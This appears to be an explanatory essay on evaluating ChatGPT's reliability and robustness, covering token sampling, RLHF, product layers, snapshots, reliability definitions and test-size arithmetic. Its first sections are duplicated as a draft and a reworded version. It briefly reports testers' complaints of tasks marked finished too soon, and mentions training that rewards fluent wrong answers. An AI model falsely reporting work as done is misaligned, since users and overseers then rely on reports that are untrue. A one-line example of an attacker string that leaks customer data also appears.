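# How reliable and robust is ChatGPT? Evaluating a commercial AI product

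## What ChatGPT is and which part of it gets tested

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. People type, speak or upload something, and it replies with text or pictures or, for some subscribers, carries out tasks. They use the same text box to ask about medication, tax law and broken Python code. A basic version is free, and subscribers get higher usage limits and stronger models. In early December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Chinese news item, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

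Buyers want to know how reliable a product is, meaning how likely it is to do what they need without failing, both today and next month. For ChatGPT, the answer depends on what the name refers to, which is much more than a language model.

### One token at a time

The core of ChatGPT is still a language model, a program with billions of numerical settings that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. It works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has a fixed vocabulary on the order of 100,000 tokens or more. To write a reply, the software feeds the model the whole conversation so far, and the model returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a special token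 that marks the end of the reply.

The formula contains a dial called temperature, written T. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are in the running, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the favourite rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 51%. A low temperature makes the output repetitive and predictable, a high one makes it varied.

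The same question can therefore get different answers even when the software is working correctly. Small differences also grow, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. A reply that happens to open with "Yes" tends to continue with reasons for yes. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the top-scoring token every time, which removes most of the variation. Some remains because servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping affects how the arithmetic is rounded, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The app has no temperature setting. Developers have been able to set the temperature for many models through OpenAI's programming interface, but not for some, including o1 and the original GPT-5.

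### From predicting text to answering questions

A model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant. Given the line "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well produce four more quiz questions, since such lines often appear in lists of questions on the web. OpenAI turned its GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) models into a chatbot with two further rounds of training. First, human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Then trainers ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate a reply. It then gradually adjusted the chatbot towards replies with higher predicted ratings. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

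The ratings measure approval rather than correctness. A rater who does not know the subject may prefer a fluent wrong answer to an awkward right one, or to an admission of ignorance, and training then pushes the model toward fluent wrong answers. Beginning with o1, which reached ChatGPT in full in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate working before they answer. This helps a lot with mathematics and code. Like the answer, the working consists of sampled tokens, so it can differ from one attempt to the next.

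### The layers around the model

Between the user and the model sits a stack of other software, and every layer can change the answer.

The system prompt is a hidden block of instructions that OpenAI places ahead of the user's words. It covers matters such as tone and the use of tools. The model also varies, both by request and by subscription plan. In August 2025, GPT-5 introduced a router that sent each request to a faster or a more thorough model depending on how hard the request looked. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the ordinary Chat tab switched to GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers on October 7, 2026, and the next day to the smaller GPT-6 Luna for people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. Only the "Pro" reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the family. About one weekly user in twelve pays anything, and some of those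 pay for Go, so the typical ChatGPT user after that change was using Luna. Most had never used Astra, so claims about what it can do don't describe the product they know.

The model in use can change within a conversation. According to OpenAI (2026), voice mode has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions since September 9, 2026.

Memory carries details from earlier conversations into new ones. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for everyone, it said the model would make better use of past chats, files and a connected Gmail account for Plus and Pro users on the web. The model may therefore receive quite different text from two people who type the same words. Web search adds pages that were not in the model's training data, and other tools let it run code, read files or operate a browser. Safety filters, separate classifiers trained to detect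 harmful content, can block a request or a reply regardless of how the main model would have handled it.

ChatGPT's answers no longer have a fixed form. Since October 2026, the Chat tab has been able to reply with a working calculator or an interactive comparison instead of a paragraph. Since then it has also been able to start answering while it is still searching and add findings later, so a researcher has to decide when an answer is finished before marking it right or wrong.

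### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

The first ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, worked in text, and had 100 million users within two months. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, along with the first plugins, which let the chatbot browse the web and run code. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, handled images and sound. OpenAI rolled out ChatGPT Search between October and December 2024. Search mattered for accuracy because a model's training data stop at a cutoff date, and the chatbot lacks later information unless it looks it up.

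OpenAI began to extend ChatGPT with agents in 2025. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools so that it can work through a task with many steps. OpenAI released Operator for websites in January, Deep Research for long cited reports in February, Codex for programming in May, and ChatGPT agent in July. ChatGPT Health, a separate space for medical questions that can draw on a user's own records, opened to a waiting list on January 7, 2026, though not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on July 9 of that year and described it as an agent for "longer, more involved tasks" that works across a customer's apps and files and returns finished documents and spreadsheets (OpenAI, 2026).

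In late September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computer. Since November, dots have also been able to make purchases. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, says that the user approves each purchase by face or fingerprint. It warns that approval alone does not confirm an order, so customers should check with the merchant. Errors can now lead to wrong purchases, such as a hotel room for the wrong night, as well as wrong text.

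ChatGPT has had seventeen main model versions in four years, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, and thirteen of them are no longer available in it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the September 3 release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap". Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released less than eleven weeks later, on November 17, along with GPT-6.2 Sol. Both were available in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and for developers, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. About a week later, the Chat tab got a version of GPT-6.2 Sol that OpenAI had tuned for chatting, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*. The GPT-5.6 models, released in June, will be retired on December 23, according to the headline of IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役*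 (2026). After that date, no main model in ChatGPT will be older than September 2026.

By OpenAI's own counts, the audience grew to 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and passed a billion active users by the end of July, a figure reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

### App, alias and snapshot

Researchers usually check such a system with a test suite, which is a set of inputs with a rule for grading the outputs. They call a suite a benchmark when they publish it for comparing models. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, applies the rule, and accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. If 870 outputs for 1,000 inputs are correct, accuracy is 87%. That figure applies only to those inputs, that rule and whatever produced the outputs, which takes some care to identify with ChatGPT.

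A tester can use the app, as customers do, and test every layer at once. This is slow, and the tester has to record the date, plan and mode, and use temporary chats so that memory of one question doesn't affect the answer to the next. Most researchers instead use the API, the programming interface that OpenAI sells to developers, which is fast and cheap. At the prices Rojas gives for GPT-6.2 Sol, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, running 1,000 questions costs $5.20 if each question has 100 tokens and each answer has 500.

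In the API, a snapshot is a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, that OpenAI promises not to change. An alias is a name that OpenAI points at different versions over time. The alias closest to the app is chat-latest, which points to the Instant model (the quick-answering one) then in use in ChatGPT. On its developer page *Chat Latest*, OpenAI warns that it will update the underlying snapshot regularly and recommends a different model for production use, meaning software that customers depend on. It gave similar advice about earlier aliases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Chat*, for example, offers that alias to developers who want to "test our latest improvements for chat use cases" but recommends plain GPT-5.1 to most developers. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI moved chat-latest to the model that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers had just received, while free users had a different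 model.

| Layer | App | API alias (chat-latest) | Dated snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Depends on plan, mode and date | The current chat model of the main paid plans; changes under the same name | One fixed version |
| System prompt | OpenAI's, hidden | The tester's own, or none | The tester's own, or none |
| Choice of model | The service and the user's settings | OpenAI, through the alias | The tester |
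| Memory | On, unless the user turns it off | None, unless the tester supplies earlier text | None, unless the tester supplies earlier text |
| Web search and tools | Built in | Only what the tester connects | Only what the tester connects |
| Safety filters | The app's filters plus the model's trained refusals | The model's refusals plus any checks on API traffic | The model's refusals plus any checks on API traffic |

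An experiment on a snapshot is clean, and others can repeat it while OpenAI still offers that version, but almost nobody outside software development uses a bare snapshot. People use the app instead, and an experiment on it is hard to repeat even a month later. The alias is a compromise, and I would not rely on it heavily either for repeatability or as evidence of how the app behaves.

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022.

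The text above is an incomplete draft, and this full version replaces it.

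## What ChatGPT is and which part of it gets tested

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. People type, speak or upload something, and it replies with text or pictures or, for some subscribers, carries out tasks. A basic version is free, and subscribers get higher usage limits and stronger models. In early December 2026, OpenAI said that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Chinese news item, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. People use the same text box to ask about subjects as different as medication and broken Python code.

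Buyers want to know how reliable a product is, meaning how likely it is to do what they need without failing, both today and next month. For ChatGPT, the answer depends on what the name covers, which is much more than a language model.

### One token at a time

The core is still the language model, a program with billions of numerical settings that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has a fixed vocabulary on the order of 100,000 tokens or more. To write a reply, the software runs a loop. It feeds the model the whole conversation so far, and the model returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The loop ends when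 the software draws a special token that marks the end of the reply.

The formula contains a dial called temperature, written T. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are in the running, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the favourite rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 51%. A low temperature makes the output predictable, a high one makes it varied.

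The same question can therefore get different answers even when nothing is broken. Small differences also grow, because each token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one. A reply that happens to open with "Yes" tends to continue with reasons for yes. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the top-scoring token, which removes most of the variation. Some remains because servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping affects how the arithmetic rounds off, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The app has no temperature setting. Developers have had one for many models, but not for some reasoning models, including o1 and the original GPT-5.

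### From predicting text to answering questions

A model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant. If it is given the line "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with four more quiz questions, because such lines are often followed by more questions on the web. OpenAI turned its GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) models into a chatbot with two further rounds of training. First, human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Then trainers ranked several of the model's replies from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate a reply, and adjusted the chatbot step by step towards replies with higher predicted ratings. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

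The ratings measure approval rather than correctness. A rater who does not know the subject may prefer a fluent wrong answer to an awkward right one, or to an admission of ignorance, and training then pushes the model toward fluent wrong answers. Beginning with o1, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate working before they answer, which helps with mathematics and code. This working is also made of sampled tokens, so it can differ from one attempt to the next.

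### The layers around the model

Between the user and the model sits a stack of other software, and every layer can change the answer.

The system prompt is a set of instructions, on matters such as tone and the use of tools, that OpenAI places before the user's words and does not show to the user. The model that answers can depend on both the request and the user's subscription plan. In August 2025, GPT-5 introduced a router, which sent each request to a faster or a more thorough model depending on how hard the request looked. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the ordinary Chat tab began moving to GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers on October 7, 2026, and to the less capable GPT-6 Luna for people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan from the next day. Only the "Pro" reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the family. Only about one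 weekly user in twelve pays for ChatGPT, and some of those pay for Go, so the typical user after that change got Luna, and reports of what Astra can do don't describe the model most people use.

The choice of model can change within a conversation. According to OpenAI (2026), voice mode has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions since September 9, 2026.

Memory carries details from earlier conversations into new ones. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for everyone, it told Plus and Pro users on the web that the model would make better use of their past chats, files and connected Gmail accounts. Two people who type the same words may therefore send the model quite different text. Web search adds pages that were not in the model's training data, and other tools let the model run code, read files or operate a browser. Safety filters, which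 are separate classifiers that look for harmful content, can block a request or a reply regardless of what the main model would have done.

ChatGPT's answers no longer have a fixed form. Since October 2026, the Chat tab has been able to reply with a working calculator or an interactive comparison instead of a paragraph. It can also start answering while it is still searching and add findings later, so researchers have to decide when an answer is finished before they can mark it right or wrong.

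### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

The first ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, took text input and replied in text, and had 100 million users within two months. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, along with the first plugins, which let the chatbot browse the web and run code. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, handled images and sound. Between October and December 2024 OpenAI rolled out ChatGPT Search. Search mattered for accuracy because a model's training data stop at a cutoff date, and the model lacks any later information unless the software looks it up.

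In 2025 OpenAI began releasing agents, which are models that software runs in a loop with tools so that they can work through tasks with many steps. It released Operator for websites in January, Deep Research for long reports in February, Codex for programming in May, and ChatGPT agent in July. ChatGPT Health, a separate space for medical questions, opened to a waiting list on January 7, 2026, though not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on July 9 that year. OpenAI (2026) described it as an agent for "longer, more involved tasks" that works across a customer's apps and files and produces finished documents and spreadsheets.

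In late September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computer. In November, it began letting the dots of Pro subscribers in the United States make purchases. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, states that the user authorizes each purchase by face or fingerprint. It also warns that approval alone does not confirm an order, so customers should check with the merchant. A failure can now result in a wrong purchase, such as a hotel room for the wrong night, as well as a wrong answer.

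ChatGPT has had seventeen main model versions in four years, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, and OpenAI has withdrawn thirteen of them. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covered the September 3 release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap". Its successor came less than eleven weeks later. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI released both models on November 17 in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and for developers. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reports that the Chat tab got its own tuned version of GPT-6.2 Sol about a week later. OpenAI will retire the GPT-5.6 models, introduced in June, on December 23, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026). After that date, no main model in ChatGPT will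 be older than September 2026.

The audience grew throughout. By its own count, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than a billion active users by the end of July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports the later figure.

### App, alias and snapshot

Evaluators usually check such a system with a test suite, a set of inputs with a rule for grading the outputs. A suite published for comparing models is called a benchmark. The grader, which applies the rule, may be a person, a program or another model. Accuracy is the number of correct outputs divided by the number of inputs, so 870 correct answers out of 1,000 give an accuracy of 87%. That result applies only to those questions, that rule and whatever produced the answers, which takes some care to identify in ChatGPT's case.

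A tester can use the app, as customers do, which tests every layer at once. This is slow, and the tester has to record the date, plan and mode, and use temporary chats so that memory of one question does not affect the answer to the next. Most researchers instead use the API, the programming interface that OpenAI sells to developers, because it is fast and cheap. At the price Rojas gives for GPT-6.2 Sol, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a test of 1,000 questions costs $5.20 if each question has 100 tokens and each answer has 500.

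The API offers models as snapshots, which are dated versions that OpenAI promises not to change, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and under aliases, which are names that OpenAI points to different versions over time. The alias closest to the app is chat-latest, which points to whichever Instant (quick-answering) model ChatGPT is using at the time. In *Chat Latest*, a page for developers, OpenAI warns that it will update the underlying snapshot regularly and recommends a different model for production use, meaning for software that customers depend on. Similarly, in *GPT-5.1 Chat*, a page about an earlier alias, OpenAI invites developers to "test our latest improvements for chat use cases" but recommends plain GPT-5.1 to most of them. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI switched chat-latest to the newest model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, while free users were getting a different model.

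| Layer | App | API alias (chat-latest) | Dated snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Depends on plan, mode and date | The current chat model of the main paid plans; changes under the same name | One fixed version |
| System prompt | OpenAI's, out of sight | The tester's own, or none | The tester's own, or none |
| Choice of model | The service and the user's settings | OpenAI, through the alias | The tester |
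| Memory | Active, unless the user turns it off | None, unless the tester supplies earlier text | None, unless the tester supplies earlier text |
| Web search and tools | Part of the service | Only what the tester connects | Only what the tester connects |
| Safety filters | The app's filters and the model's own refusals | The model's own refusals and any checks on API traffic | The model's own refusals and any checks on API traffic |

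A snapshot allows a clean experiment that others can repeat for as long as OpenAI offers that version, but almost nobody outside software development uses one directly. Most people use the app, where an experiment is hard to repeat even a month later. The alias is an awkward compromise because OpenAI can change the model behind it, and it still lacks most of the app's layers. For example, OpenAI's page for chat-latest lists a knowledge cutoff of August 31, 2025. A tester who asks about an event in 2026 without connecting a search tool will record a failure, while an app user with search running might get the right answer.

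### A closed service that changes and is for sale

Some companies publish the weights, or numerical settings, of their models. Anyone can download such a model, run the same file years later, fix the random draws and examine the model's internal workings. If two laboratories get different scores, they can compare their set-ups line by line to find out why.

ChatGPT allows very little of this. When its score on a test suite drops, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the model, the system prompt or a filter. Testing also sends the questions to OpenAI, which may train later models on the conversations unless the user opts out. Once a suite's questions have entered the training data, a problem known as contamination, the suite no longer shows how the model handles something new.

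OpenAI also releases changes in stages, so two people testing ChatGPT on the same day may be using different versions. When GPT-6.1 Terra reached ChatGPT Work in October 2026, OpenAI said that some Plus and Pro users might find it in the default presets where others had GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI may well withdraw a model before a paper that tested it is published.

A subscriber wants to know how well ChatGPT will work in everyday use on the plan they pay for, whereas a scientist may be content to learn that a model can solve a problem under good conditions. The seller also decides who sees a model early and in what state. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers complained before the launch of GPT-6.2 about unproductive loops, confusing replies and tasks marked as finished too soon. OpenAI answered that some testers had probably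 missed last-minute improvements, but conceded that the experience still needed work. OpenAI may well be right about the improvements, but readers of those reviews cannot run the earlier version to check.

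## What reliability and robustness mean, and the kinds of test

Two people using the same version of ChatGPT can disagree about how reliable it is and both be right if, for example, one uses it to summarise emails and the other to check dosage tables in a veterinary manual. Long before chatbots, software engineers developed a definition of reliability that allows for this. It applies fairly well to ChatGPT, although some researchers who test AI agents have doubts.

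### Service, conditions and exposure

Engineers define reliability as the probability that software will run without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. *Software Reliability Theory* credits this wording to a 1991 American standard, and NIST, the US standards agency, uses a similar definition in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). Anyone who calls ChatGPT reliable therefore has to say what service the user requires, under what conditions, and over how much use, which engineers call exposure.

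The conditions are tedious to write down but not difficult: plan, mode, date, language, tools, and whether memory is on. Exposure takes more thought. The control software of an aircraft runs continuously, so its engineers count hours, but a chatbot acts only when someone asks it something. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, count tasks instead. In their method, HIP-LLM, reliability is the probability that a model gets through the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks arrive at random from a given pattern of use. If each task succeeds with probability θ, independently of the others, then

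R(n) = θ^n

A chatbot that gets 99 tasks in 100 right has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 tasks without a failure.

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, so HIP-LLM applies only where each task starts in a new chat with nothing carried over. ChatGPT's memory breaks that condition, because a mistake it stores in one chat can cause a wrong answer in a later one.

The required service is the hardest part to define. Ordinary software comes with a specification, and a failure is a departure from it. ChatGPT has no specification that would settle whether an email is too curt or whether "I don't know" was an acceptable reply. *Software Reliability Theory* says a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. That definition works for a frozen screen but works badly for a chatbot, whose worst failures are often fluent false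 statements that the user never notices. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from a grader's judgement of whether one occurred. A grader can miss a failure or reject a good answer, so the reliability calculation should include the grader's error rate.

Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, uses an invented customer-support chatbot to show how specific a definition has to be. One unit of use is one conversation about a disputed bill. It starts with the customer's first message and ends when the chatbot answers, passes the case to staff or reaches a length limit, or when the customer gives up. A serious failure is materially wrong advice, a leak of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is over. Awkward wording in a correct answer would not count as a serious failure.

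### Reliability and its neighbours

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave 257 short programming problems to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It solved 47.1% of them at the first attempt and 49.4% at least once in three attempts. Whether one success in three attempts is useful depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer who can run each answer and discard the broken ones has more or less what they need, but someone who asks three times whether two medicines interact, and gets one right answer and two wrong ones, has no way to tell which is right.

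NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in varied circumstances. Robustness is therefore measured against the system's own normal performance, even if that is poor. A chatbot that answers 40% of questions correctly, both as the tester first wrote them and after rewording, is robust to rewording but too inaccurate to rely on. Conversely, a service may fail when questions arrive in an unusual layout, yet be reliable for users who never use that layout.

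Consistency is how similar a model's results are across repeated attempts at the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, take the share of successes p, and score the task as (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures, while three successes score only 0.04. A service that gives every customer the same wrong refund rule is therefore perfectly consistent. It is easier to repair than one that approves a refund three times in five, because it fails the same way each time. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts only the tasks that a model solves in all k attempts.

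Reliability measures count all failures equally unless someone sorts them by severity, whereas safety depends on the harm failures do. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed at 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, and the other occasionally deletes shared documents permanently. Their failure rates are equal, but the second agent's failures do more harm. A harder case is an airline agent that skips the identity check for a caller who really is the account holder, then makes the right booking without harming anyone. This counts as a failure only if the airline made the check part of the required service, but skipping it is unsafe either way because an impostor could exploit the same shortcut next time.

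Zhao argues that a sample of ordinary use cannot measure the security risk from attackers, because they choose their inputs in response to the defences. Suppose that an odd string of characters makes a support chatbot print another customer's address. Honest customers almost never type that string, so it adds almost nothing to their probability of seeing a failure, but an attacker who finds it will use it repeatedly.

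### A rival definition

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton define "reliability" differently, as a combination of consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. They try to measure all four independently of how often the agent succeeds. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks for agents. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but the overall reliability score rose only a little.

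Greater capability guarantees reliability only at 100% accuracy, where a model is trivially consistent. Below that, two models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, since one may always fail on the same tasks while the other fails on different tasks every time.

However, their overall reliability score can be a perfect 1 for an agent that fails most of its tasks, because the formula leaves out accuracy. An agent would get this score if it solved the same one of twenty tasks on every run, by the same steps and at the same cost, correctly predicted its failure on the other nineteen, and was unaffected by rewording and technical faults. A customer who needs the other nineteen tasks would not call this agent reliable. The formula also leaves out safety, which they report separately so that an average cannot hide rare disasters. The measures are useful for diagnosis, and Rabanser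 and colleagues present them as a complement to accuracy and a working set of measurements rather than a redefinition of reliability.

They also argue that the engineers' definition does not yet fit agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so "failure" is ambiguous. It can encounter any web page or tool, so its requests have no fixed distribution. Its surroundings also keep changing. Zhao replies that difficulties like these require more careful modelling but don't change what reliability means. However, he restricts his own proposal to language-model services and leaves full agents for later work. The two positions are closer than they look, because the engineers' definition is usable now for questions put to ChatGPT in the Chat tab, but nobody can yet specify the conditions the definition requires for a "dot" that shops on the open web.

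### The failure probability as a sum

Let P(x) be the share of a user's requests that are of type x, and let q(x) be the probability that the service fails on a request of that type. The probability that it fails on the user's next request is

p_fail = Σ_x P(x) · q(x)

where the sum runs over all types of request. In Zhao's simplest version q(x) is either 0 or 1, because a conventional program in a fixed state always responds to the same input in the same way. ChatGPT draws its tokens at random, so q(x) can lie anywhere in between.

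Engineers call the list of shares P(x) the operational profile. The sum depends on both the user, who determines P(x), and the service, which largely determines q(x). Two of the test suites that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used show how much the profile can matter. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H of multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams. The last two columns here give the formula's results for users who send the two kinds of question in different proportions.

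| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 83.8% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 85.2% |

For GPT-4o, the first mix gives 0.8 × 90.9% + 0.2 × 55.2% = 83.8%, and the second gives 0.2 × 90.9% + 0.8 × 55.2% = 62.3%. The second user therefore sees more than twice as many failures from the same model with the same test results. Over ten tasks in a row, the first user has about a 17% chance of seeing no failures, and the second has less than 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score barely changes between the mixes because its two test scores are close together. GPT-4o scores higher than Claude only if at least 97% of a user's questions are yes/no questions.

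GPT-4o's score of 55.2% is somewhat doubtful, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same exam questions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also place GPT-4o second among four models when they describe their plots for that test, although its score is the lowest by a wide margin. A formatting or grading error would explain the score at least as well as poor reading would. The arithmetic in the example is sound, but the result is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

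The mixes are invented too, and HIP-LLM's experiments mostly use dataset sizes in place of real usage data. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes how a team can estimate a profile from its own usage log. The team groups requests of similar difficulty into categories and counts the requests in each. Since a short log is weak evidence, the method adds a small fixed number s of imaginary requests without assigning them to categories. In the standard form of this calculation, if m of M logged requests fall in a category, its estimated share ranges from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s). If 10 of 50 logged requests are exam-style questions and s = 2, their estimated share is 19% to 23%. GPT-4o's success rate for this user would then be between 82.7% and 84.0%, without allowing for chance in the log or the test scores.

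### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate failure

People test software to find and fix faults, or to learn how often it will fail if they ship it as it is. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call the first debug testing and the second operational testing. Zhao calls the second acceptance testing, and compares the two to driving lessons, where the instructor makes the learner repeat whatever goes wrong, and a driving test, where the examiner wants to see something like a normal drive.

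A fault-finding suite is full of hard and suspicious cases because faults are most likely there, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often users will see failures. An acceptance suite draws its cases from the operational profile. It may find fewer new faults, but it gives the buyer a better estimate of how reliable the product will be in use.

Fixing many bugs can leave software almost exactly as reliable for its users as it was before. The classic example comes from Edward Adams, who studied nine large IBM software products in the 1980s. Zhao reports that about a third of the observed faults each appeared on average once in 5,000 years of running. They were found because many customers ran the same software. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as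 much.

At ChatGPT's scale, even a very rare fault can occur every day. If each of 1.2 billion users met a certain fault once in 5,000 years on average, it would still occur about 240,000 times a year, or more than 600 times a day. Absurd answers can therefore circulate on social media every day even if the service almost never gives one to any particular person. The screenshots prove that the fault exists, but they are almost useless for measuring how often it occurs.

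Fault-finding can still be worthwhile. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches mathematically, by the reliability of the program after the tester has removed every failure found, and each did better in some cases. Debug testing does well when the tester guesses well where the faults are, and badly when it finds many trivial failures but misses a common one. Their model assumes that a repair creates no new failures, which is doubtful for ChatGPT. A language model usually has no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining it or editing its system prompt can change its answers to unrelated questions.

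One set of tests can serve both purposes if the tester tracks the proportion of each kind of request in the tests and in real use. Suppose hard requests make up 5% of real use but half of a 200-question suite, and the service fails on 30 of the 100 hard questions and 2 of the 100 ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 16%. Weighted by real use, it is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%. Zhao adds that weighting cannot make up for kinds of request that the tester left out.

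### One request in many wordings

A profile cannot list every sentence a user might type, so it groups them. For example, "how do I cancel my subscription" and "end my plan pls" count as one kind of request. This grouping is harmless for a pocket calculator, which gives 42 for 17+25 with or without spaces around the plus sign, but a language model may handle one wording well and another badly.

Zhao deals with this by adding a layer to the profile. For each request d, a second distribution K(x | d) records how often the users in question express it as the particular input x. If s(x) is the probability that the service succeeds on that input, its probability of success on the request is

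Σ_x K(x | d) · s(x)

Local probabilistic robustness is Zhao's term for how often a system succeeds on a question across the different ways users ask it. Suppose 70% of customers ask a billing question in plain English, and the chatbot succeeds 95% of the time. The other 30% ask it in a mixture of English and Spanish, and the chatbot succeeds 60% of the time. Its success rate on that question is 84.5%, but a tester who tried only the plain English version would report 95%.

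Robustness in this sense is part of reliability, and how often each variation occurs in real use matters as much as the variation itself. A tester who generates a thousand paraphrases by machine learns that some of them break the service, but still has to find out whether people write like that. If the original sample of requests contained customers' real wordings, the failure rate already includes failures caused by this variation, and deducting separately for poor robustness would count the same failures twice.

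### How many clean conversations are enough

The company will accept Zhao's hypothetical support chatbot only if the tests show, with 95% confidence, that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The threshold is made up, but the statistics are standard.

Suppose the true failure probability is p. The probability that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. A service that fails in exactly 2.5% of conversations should not pass, so the tester picks n large enough to make a clean run by such a service unlikely:

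0.975^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.975 ≈ 118.3

The company therefore needs 119 conversations in a row without a serious failure. If it plans from the start to tolerate one failure, it needs 188. To claim "below 0.1%", it needs 2,995 conversations without a serious failure.

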